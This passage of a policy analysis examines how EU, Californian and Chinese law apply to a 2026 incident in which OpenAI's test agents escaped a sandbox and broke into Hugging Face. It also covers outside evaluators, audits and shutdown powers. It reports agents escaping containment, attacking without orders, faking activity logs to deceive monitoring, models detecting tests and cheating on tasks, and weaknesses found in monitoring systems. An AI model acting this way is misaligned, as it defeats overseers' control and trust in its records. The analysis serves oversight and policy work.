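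Pistillo's analysis helps more with everyday internal use than with the July incident. He reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as ending at the first deployment, whether inside or outside the company. Even on his reading, the test would probably still be excluded if OpenAI had only tested the prototype, but the Act might apply if employees in the EU had also used it for product work.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the Act, which defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The agents did reach the real world, but an accidental escape doesn't fit this definition well.

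The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties for advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. She also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape from testing, in May. The Commission therefore seems to think that companies must report at least some accidents during testing. If that duty also covered the July break-in, OpenAI would have had five days to report it under the Code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, even though nobody was hurt. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and may open formal investigations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

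Even the Commission's view leaves a gap if the duties during training depend on a later release. Suppose two companies train identical models and run the same hacking test in the same kind of sandbox. One plans to sell its model in Europe, so it has to assess systemic risks throughout development. The other plans to keep its model for its own researchers in California and can argue that it has no such duty, even though its sandbox is no safer.

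In the July incident, the Act probably applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear whether it applied to the more capable prototype. Pistillo objects to this kind of result in general, because excluding internal general-purpose models would leave the Act covering weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. A court might find that persuasive, or it might decide that the Act is a law about products and that legislators would have to amend it to cover anything else.

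### SB 53 and the state's threshold

SB 53 has no general exclusion for testing, and its definition of a frontier model does not depend on release. The state's reporting form even has to ask whether an incident involved internal use. The difficulty is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

| Critical safety incident | Did the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
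| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, nobody reported stolen weights or an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, the damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
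| A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm. The definition of catastrophic risk describes attacks by a model without human oversight, but this one did too little damage to qualify.

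Deception is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) examined each element of the definition. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report in late August, after Snow had spoken, supplied some of the missing evidence. An agent that fakes its own activity log is deceiving whoever reads the log and interfering with monitoring.

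The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because it covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody expected an attack on another company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that.

The remaining element is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the most difficult to satisfy. It concerns the risk that an event reveals, not the damage it causes. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a disaster with 50 victims. But when hundreds of agents coordinate an attack nobody ordered and falsify their records, they reveal considerable risk. The state's reading was defensible on 10 August but harder to defend by the end of the month.

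A developer shouldn't have to settle such an argument before it knows whether it must file a report. As Arnold and Llerena point out, people often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether it poses a greater risk, without the information a report is supposed to provide. The report would also have given the state little information, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

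SB 53 also required OpenAI to follow its own framework, including its promises about internal use, and this duty may have mattered more. If the test broke one of those promises, the Attorney General could seek a fine even though the incident was not reportable. He has announced an investigation. But the duty helps only if the company promised something specific about containing its tests.

### What SB 1047 might have changed

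SB 1047 never took effect, so we can only guess how it would have affected the July incident. It would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable companion only if both models cost enough and used enough computing power, which seems likely. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the incident.

The bill's duties before training would only partly have addressed the risk of a model escaping. The required security measures were meant to stop people from stealing, misusing or unsafely modifying a model, not to keep the model itself from escaping. The ability to shut a model down helps only after someone notices what it is doing. The written protocol could have covered containment, but the developer would have decided how.

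OpenAI also would not have had to complete its risk assessment before the test, because the bill exempted use for "reasonable evaluation". The Attorney General might have argued that it was unreasonable to run so many agents without filters in a sandbox they could escape. OpenAI could have replied that the sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

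SB 1047's incident definition fits much better. It covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the failure of an important technical control. Both happened here, and neither required an injury or proof of deception. The event still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it qualified, but on fewer grounds than it has under SB 53.

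There is a strong case that all this would have changed little. OpenAI already had a safety policy and a sandbox, so it might have run the same test on the same day even if a law had required written precautions. If OpenAI had learned of its models' role on 13 July, it would have had to tell the Attorney General by 16 July, five days before it told the public. OpenAI says it contacted the authorities anyway. The first annual audits would have begun only in 2026, and the state's first safety guidance was not due until January 2027.

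The best reply is that the bill might have prompted scrutiny in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If those earlier events met the bill's definition of a safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report them within 72 hours, more than a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. The Attorney General could then have demanded the unredacted protocol and asked why similar tests were continuing. An auditor might have asked the same question. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors in 2024, argues that California could by now have had mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such losses of control.

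Whether these questions would have stopped the July test depends on what OpenAI reported in May and how quickly officials understood it. Under SB 1047, the state would probably have learned more, and sooner, but there is much less reason to think the law would have kept the agents inside the sandbox.

### Proposals to change SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company had opposed the law before it passed and was the first major AI company to ask for changes. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity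 throughout development.

OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, which makes it too narrow. It would not cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because no other party would be involved. It also might not cover the theft of an unreleased model's weights, because the model itself would have done nothing.

Arnold and Llerena propose a wider duty. Developers would report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. A state agency could adjust the list, since some events will become familiar and others will prove more important.

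A list this wide could produce more reports than the agency can handle. METR found in 2026 that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, so a large developer might see such attempts every day. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report most events periodically, in aggregate, and send urgent reports only for the most severe. They also warn against tying a reporting duty to a risk assessment that the law does not require, which is the flaw in SB 53's summaries of internal use.

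California's legislators have since gone further than either proposal. On 7 December 2026 they introduced a package that would, among other things, temporarily ban self-improving AI and require safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One new bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

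Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker have introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, whose duties depend entirely on what a company does internally. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the act would apply to the five fastest-moving AI companies. It would limit the share of computing power each could devote to AI that improves AI, and require independently verified monthly safety reports. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

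The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* had already listed self-improving AI among the challenges California still has to respond to, and a law that takes effect only on release cannot address it. But compliance with the limit may be hard to measure. If an engineer asks a model to fix a bug in the software that trains the next model, the state would have to decide whether the computing power used for that task counts toward the limit. A company that wanted to stay under the limit could label much of its research as ordinary maintenance.

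By early December 2026, none of these bills had passed and SB 53's definition of an incident had not changed. OpenAI's request had not yet been adopted.

### Whether duties should begin before release

Tying a safety duty to release has advantages. A regulator can see when a company launches a product, but may not know when it is running a test. Release also exposes the model to far more people, some of them hostile, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. If the state requires approval at all, just before release is a sensible time for it.

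But a duty that starts on release would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype, which helped to break into Hugging Face even though the company did not intend to release it. Ordinary law may not fill this gap. A person who hacked Hugging Face on purpose would probably have committed a crime under American law, but a company whose agents did so without being asked may not have, because hacking offences generally require intent. In the EU, one legal scholar told Soares, manufacturers can argue under product liability law that a product left their control against their will. A victim may still be able to sue for negligence, but only after the break-in.

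Duties that apply during testing could discourage testing. If every escape from a test environment leads to an investigation, a company may choose easier tests or leave the model's safeguards on, and so learn less about the model. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum set of tests and by penalising companies for concealing incidents rather than for having them.

Early duties could also burden ordinary research, which is presumably why the EU and China exclude it. A computing threshold avoids most of this burden. A university group that trains a small model to study deception would use far less than 10^26 FLOP and so would face no new duties.

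Governments already regulate other dangerous research, whether or not it leads to a product. For example, they regulate how laboratories store lethal pathogens and who may enter those laboratories. Stix and colleagues find similar features in the rules for new chemicals and pesticides, including risk evaluations, limits on internal access and disclosure of critical safety information to the authorities.

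Developers of frontier models should have different duties at each stage. Before training, a developer cannot predict much about what the model will be able to do, as California's legislators found when they tried to require such predictions. But it can secure its computers, write its safety protocol and tell the state that training is starting. After training, the developer can assess the finished model, and SB 1047 was right to require this before internal deployment rather than public release. Duties that concern customers, such as publishing a transparency report, can wait until release.

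The July incident suggests that a duty could also begin just before a developer tests a powerful model with its safeguards off, a point that none of these laws singles out. The developer could be required to show that its sandbox had survived a serious attempt to break out, and that someone would notice within minutes if an agent reached the internet. This would delay some tests, but OpenAI accepted slower research anyway when it introduced strict controls on its research systems after the break-in.

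## Who checks the developer's claims

If a law requires a developer to show that its sandbox is secure, somebody has to examine the evidence and decide whether to believe it. This could be the developer's own staff, a private firm the developer hires, outside evaluators who work inside the company for weeks or months, or the state. They differ in what they can see, whom they answer to and whether they may tell the public what they find.

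### Four kinds of checker

A company's own staff usually know the most about how its models were tested. The engineer who built a sandbox knows which shortcuts she took. But she answers to managers who want to finish the test and release the model, and the company decides what to publish. The EU AI Act relies on companies' internal checks for most high-risk systems.

A private body has some distance from the product, but the developer normally chooses and pays it. This is true of notified bodies and many of the external evaluators that the EU's Code of Practice calls for, and it would have been true of SB 1047's annual auditors. The AI Act tries to limit the influence of the fee. Article 31, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bars a notified body from selling consultancy services that conflict with its independent judgement.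 Article 45 requires it to tell the national authority when it refuses or withdraws a certificate, so a provider cannot hide a refusal.

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but sit in the developer's offices and use its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this might be worthwhile. First, outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release, too late to catch a loss of control during internal deployment. Apollo points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Second, some models can detect that they are being tested. Third, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testers who have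 only the model cannot see those procedures.

The state does not need the developer's money or goodwill, and it can have a legal right to information. Without that right, it may know only what is public. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained after the break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

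| Checker | What it can see | Whom it answers to | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Whatever the company lets them see | The company's management | Whatever the company approves |
| EU notified body | Technical file and quality system, and the model itself as a last resort | The national authority that designated it, though the provider pays | Tells authorities about refusals; no duty to publish its report |
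| SB 1047 auditor (never law) | Unredacted documents and internal controls | The developer that hired it, under a state agency's rules | Developer publishes a redacted report |
| External evaluator under the EU Code | The model, unless the developer qualifies to skip the step | The developer | Depends on its agreement with the developer |
| METR at Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, though Anthropic grants the access | Its findings; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
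| OpenAI's embedded assessors | An agreed scope | Their own organisations, though OpenAI grants the access | Their findings; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models it demands | European Commission | Limited by rules on trade secrets |
| Chinese reviewers | The company's filing and the chatbot's answers | Cyberspace Administration of China | Only the services they accept |

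The Chinese reviewers have the most power over a release but perhaps see the least of the company. Although they can test a chatbot for as long as they like, they rely on the developer for information about its training. An evaluator embedded in the company sees more of its work but has less power over the release.

### How many checkers there are

Under the AI Act, the Commission must publish and update a list of notified bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*. A guide by Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, reports that in early 2026 member states had formally designated only a few for AI, and several had not yet set up the authority that designates them. A vendor's guide is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the EU's own explanation for postponing the high-risk rules. The quality of the bodies may also vary, because states can choose how to organise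 designation and market oversight. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus has made one commissioner responsible for both, while Finland has divided its duties among several authorities.

The shortage matters most for products such as face-matching software. For frontier models, the EU depends on the AI Office. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Just before the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. The figures may differ only because the sources used different definitions of who belongs to the unit. In May, five members of the Parliament had warned the Commission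 that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

The unit's 36 staff may be enough for an annual look at each developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work. At 44 working weeks a year, 36 people could complete about 58 such studies if they did nothing else. Covering each of the Code's four named risks once a year at ten companies would take 40 studies. But the staff must also read frameworks and model reports, follow up incidents and build legal cases, and developers release new models every few months. METR also had Anthropic's cooperation, while the AI Office and its contractors struggled to get access even to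 Anthropic's Mythos model before the new powers took effect.

The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, and the European Commission has filled all 60 places for renewable two-year terms. Most members work in academia. If at least 31 members agree, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to close it or take measures such as demanding information or evaluating the model.

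The panel has little power to gather its own evidence. To get documents from a developer, the member in charge of a task needs the backing of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office can still refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the request succeeds, only that member and up to two colleagues may read the documents. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so an expert who prepares an alert on her own initiative works unpaid. Alerts are therefore likely to work best when the evidence is already public and a respected body is needed to force a decision about it. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about recent losses of control, most of which companies had already disclosed themselves.

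### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most thorough outside checks of frontier developers in 2026 have come from agreements that no statute requires. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work. Six of them have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information defined in advance, but it also decides what falls into them.

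OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. Apollo insisted on a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site exercise to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

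Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices but that OpenAI has fallen short of the pledge. Evaluators can still do useful work within a narrow scope, but the company decides what they can't examine.

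Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Anthropic says the pledge is to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", but does not mention any terms for vetoes, redactions or publication, which companies presumably settle in their own contracts. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's pilot already satisfies the accord, which suggests that the pledge does not demand much.

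METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction works in practice. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

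Anthropic's reason for redacting is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help others do so. But a company can weaken a report by redacting evidence, even without a veto. If METR concludes that a model is dangerous and Anthropic removes the supporting facts, outsiders will have only METR's word against the company's. A regulator could read the full version without exposing it to competitors, but neither company's arrangement depends on a regulator doing so.

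### Whether the checkers are independent

METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free access to their models and free credit for running them. It can afford to refuse fees because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to METR. Most auditors could not do the same and would need to charge the developer.

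An evaluator can depend on a company for more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end its access at will. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has also conceded that its need for good relations with companies affected its process and some of its judgements in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

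Gyges wrote in September, before there was any evidence from the new arrangement, and some of that evidence counts against him. In November METR disputed one of Anthropic's safety claims. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. A captive evaluator would probably not have published that. But this is only one uncomfortable finding, about a company that invited METR in, and nobody knows how METR would behave if it could lose access to every frontier developer because of its next report.

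Anthropic can revoke its embedded evaluators' access. It compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for regulators and the bank cannot remove them. The comparison would be much stronger if a law gave evaluators the right to stay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

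Personal connections will be harder to avoid because so few people know the subject. Of the 18 writers and advisers listed on Ziosi and colleagues' report about verifying developers' claims, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the Californian agency that receives incident reports. A fourth works at Transluce. The EU's Scientific Panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and both organisations now work inside OpenAI. The panel's rules bar members from being employed by a developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. But members are appointed in a personal capacity, and the rules do not directly address agreements between a developer and a member's employer. Hobbhahn and Wijk could usefully contribute to a discussion of OpenAI, but they should probably not vote on an alert about it.

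The EU was still working out what independence means for external evaluators under the Code of Practice almost a year after experts finished the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to a workshop, planned for July, on evaluators' independence and qualifications. SB 1047 would have left similar questions to binding rules from a state agency. A legislature could go further and have a public body assign the auditor, funded by a levy on developers. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could not rehire an auditor for being lenient.

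### The case for a mandatory outside audit

Voluntary checks cover only companies that agree to them, and only for as long as they agree. A mandatory audit would also cover a developer that has never given an evaluator access, and a company could not stop one because it disliked the early results. Illinois has accepted this argument and will require audits starting in 2027. There are two substantial objections.

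One problem with requiring audits is that there are too few competent auditors. If a law required audits before there were enough, developers might have to wait or hire firms that could do little more than superficial checks. This is a realistic concern because there are few notified bodies. Competence is also hard to judge. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results difficult to compare. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

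Yet a small team can find a lot. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, from two people in three weeks. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a first round of audits would need perhaps dozens of experts. Larger firms are also entering the market. Anthropic already works with the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator.

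The shortage of specialists also affects some parts of an audit more than others. Suppose a developer has promised to run a hacking test before each internal deployment, have two managers approve the results and keep the logs. A competent general auditor could check that the developer did all of this, but judging whether the hacking test was any good takes a specialist. A law could require the general audit immediately and phase in the specialist review as more specialists become available, starting with the companies that have the most capable models.

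That answer makes the other objection more pressing, because the checks that are easy to staff may reveal little about safety. Birch, the imaginary developer with the lax virology threshold, would easily pass a compliance audit. Compliance and safety can also differ in the other direction. In a real case, METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed a line in the company's plan but that the risk was still low.

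Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She considers talk of auditing premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then try the methods that worked, and independent scientists could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

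Cotra's argument is convincing for loss of control, where the science is weakest, but less so for audits in general. Auditors can already check whether a developer has kept a precise promise, such as running a named test or encrypting the model's weights. Compliance audits also discourage lying, which matters because SB 53 relies heavily on what developers report.

The objection is decisive against a law that only requires auditors to check compliance. METR's attacks on monitoring systems found holes that would have existed even if the developers had kept every promise they had made about monitoring. An audit law should therefore give auditors access to internal systems, let them investigate dangers that the developer's plan ignores, and require them to say whether the plan is adequate. The state should receive the full report, because the public version may lack the most important evidence.

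## The power to stop a model: shutdown, suspension and withdrawal

An auditor can report that a developer's safety plan is inadequate, but somebody else has to stop the model. People use "kill switch" for several legal tools. A law can require a developer to be able to turn its model off, let an authority order the developer to turn the model off or take it off the market, or bar the developer from releasing it at all. An authority can force a shutdown only if it has the legal power to order one and the developer has the technical ability to carry it out.

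### Full shutdown under SB 1047

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and all operation of the model and its derivatives. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that this excluded copies outside the developer's control, such as those other people had made from released weights. The bill required the developer to be able to carry out a shutdown "promptly" but set no time limit or method.

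The developer's safety protocol had to state when the developer would use this ability. Suppose a protocol required a shutdown whenever an agent reached the internet without permission and staff could not stop it within an hour. A developer that let such an agent run for three hours would have violated its protocol and therefore broken the law.

Under SB 1047 as the California Legislature passed it, only a court could have ordered a shutdown. The Attorney General would have had to sue over a violation and persuade a judge to grant an injunction.

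SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down the models their customers trained or ran on them. This could have helped if a developer rented its computers and its own shutdown mechanism failed.

The duty to maintain a shutdown capability is one of the easier safety duties to check. An inspector can pick a running job, ask the developer to stop it and time how long that takes. SB 1047 required an annual review of the capability but did not require a test like this.

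### Withdrawal under Article 93

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (official text, AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with the request.

Any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission requests measures to reduce a risk, it must also have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat the condition. Read literally, it lets the Commission take a model off the market with less evidence than it needs to demand better safeguards. A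 court would probably resist that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model before taking either step.

The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), a website of EU legal texts. That law gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

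Withdrawal and recall are remedies for products on a market, so it is not clear that they would let the Commission stop a training run. A company could also comply by cutting off European customers while its own researchers in California kept using the model.

### Suspension in China

China's deep synthesis rules let officials act on a looser test and with less procedure. If the internet regulator or another responsible department finds a "significant information security risk", it can order a service provider or its technical supporter to suspend new content, new accounts or "other related services", and to fix the problem. The rules, as translated by Digital Policy Alert, do not define a significant risk, require a hearing before the order or set an end date for it. A company would have to rely on general administrative law to challenge the order.

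Under China's deepfake rules, app stores must act against non-compliant apps without waiting for an order. This makes the system fast, but a company has little protection if officials suspend a harmless service for political reasons. The power to suspend applies to services, so it does not cover a model that a company only trains and tests.

### A hosted model and a downloaded one

How well each tool works depends largely on where the copies of the model are:

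| Tool | Model that runs only on the developer's computers | Open-weight model that people have already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to be able to shut down (SB 1047, never law) | Developer can stop training and every copy | Developer can stop only its own copies |
| Order to withdraw or recall (EU) | Ends supply in the EU | Ends the developer's own distribution in the EU; existing copies still work |
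| Order to suspend a service (China) | Ends the public service in China | Can end each Chinese service built on the model, but not private use |
| Bar on release | Keeps the model from the public, if imposed in time | Too late |

Even a hosted model may be hard to stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across data centres around the world, built to avoid any single point of failure, and that the developer may not control all of them. For instance, a developer that sells its model through another company's cloud may need that company's help to shut it down.

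Once a model can be downloaded, the speed of copying matters more than the law's definitions. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows that the EU's rules cover free distribution, because "making available on the market" includes supply free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. But a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit connection can download in about 53 minutes. Thousands of people could have copies before a ten-day period for the developer's response ended.

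One advantage of the Chinese approach is that officials deal with each company that offers a service, so they can suspend ten chatbots built on the same open model even if its developer is abroad. They still cannot stop a person who runs the model at home. Only a ban on release that applies before the first upload can do that. If legislators can impose only one strict check before release, they should therefore apply it to the publication of weights.

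### How companies stop their own models

OpenAI has stopped some of its work several times without an order from any authority since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, reports that the company first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

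One reason was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. In the framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Fortune calls the promise voluntary, although SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. OpenAI allowed some Astra training to continue under stricter security rules. It also decides when the safeguards are good enough, so outsiders can hardly judge whether it kept the promise.

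Anthropic, by contrast, had argued days before OpenAI's statement that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were free to decide either way.

Under a rule OpenAI also set in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a security alert of the most serious kind was false. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed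 for the most serious alerts. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new system that tracks research jobs that use a model and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitor or a member of staff marks the job as stopped, and the servers refuse its next request for output when they check its permission. There is a delay because the servers store recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again. The system covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI says it can already take its customer services offline by other means.

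The 35 seconds start only when a person decides to stop the job or an automatic monitor triggers the stop. In September, an automatic stop at the first alert would have left the agent online for less than 13 minutes. If staff had used their full 30 minutes to examine the alert, it would have been online for about 43 minutes. Both are much shorter than the roughly 160 minutes it was actually online, but most of that shorter time would still have gone on noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Any legal limit on shutdown time should therefore run from the first alert. Otherwise, a company could take a long time to decide and still comply, as long as the shutdown itself was fast.

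### Whether a court or an official should decide

The US government has already used export law to stop two frontier models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off all customers to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government withdrew the order on 30 June.

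Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, complained that the department had had to use export law "awkwardly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

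The bill has two gaps. The Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not on a test result alone. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The text dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Had it been law, OpenAI could have argued that its agents were in a structured test. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

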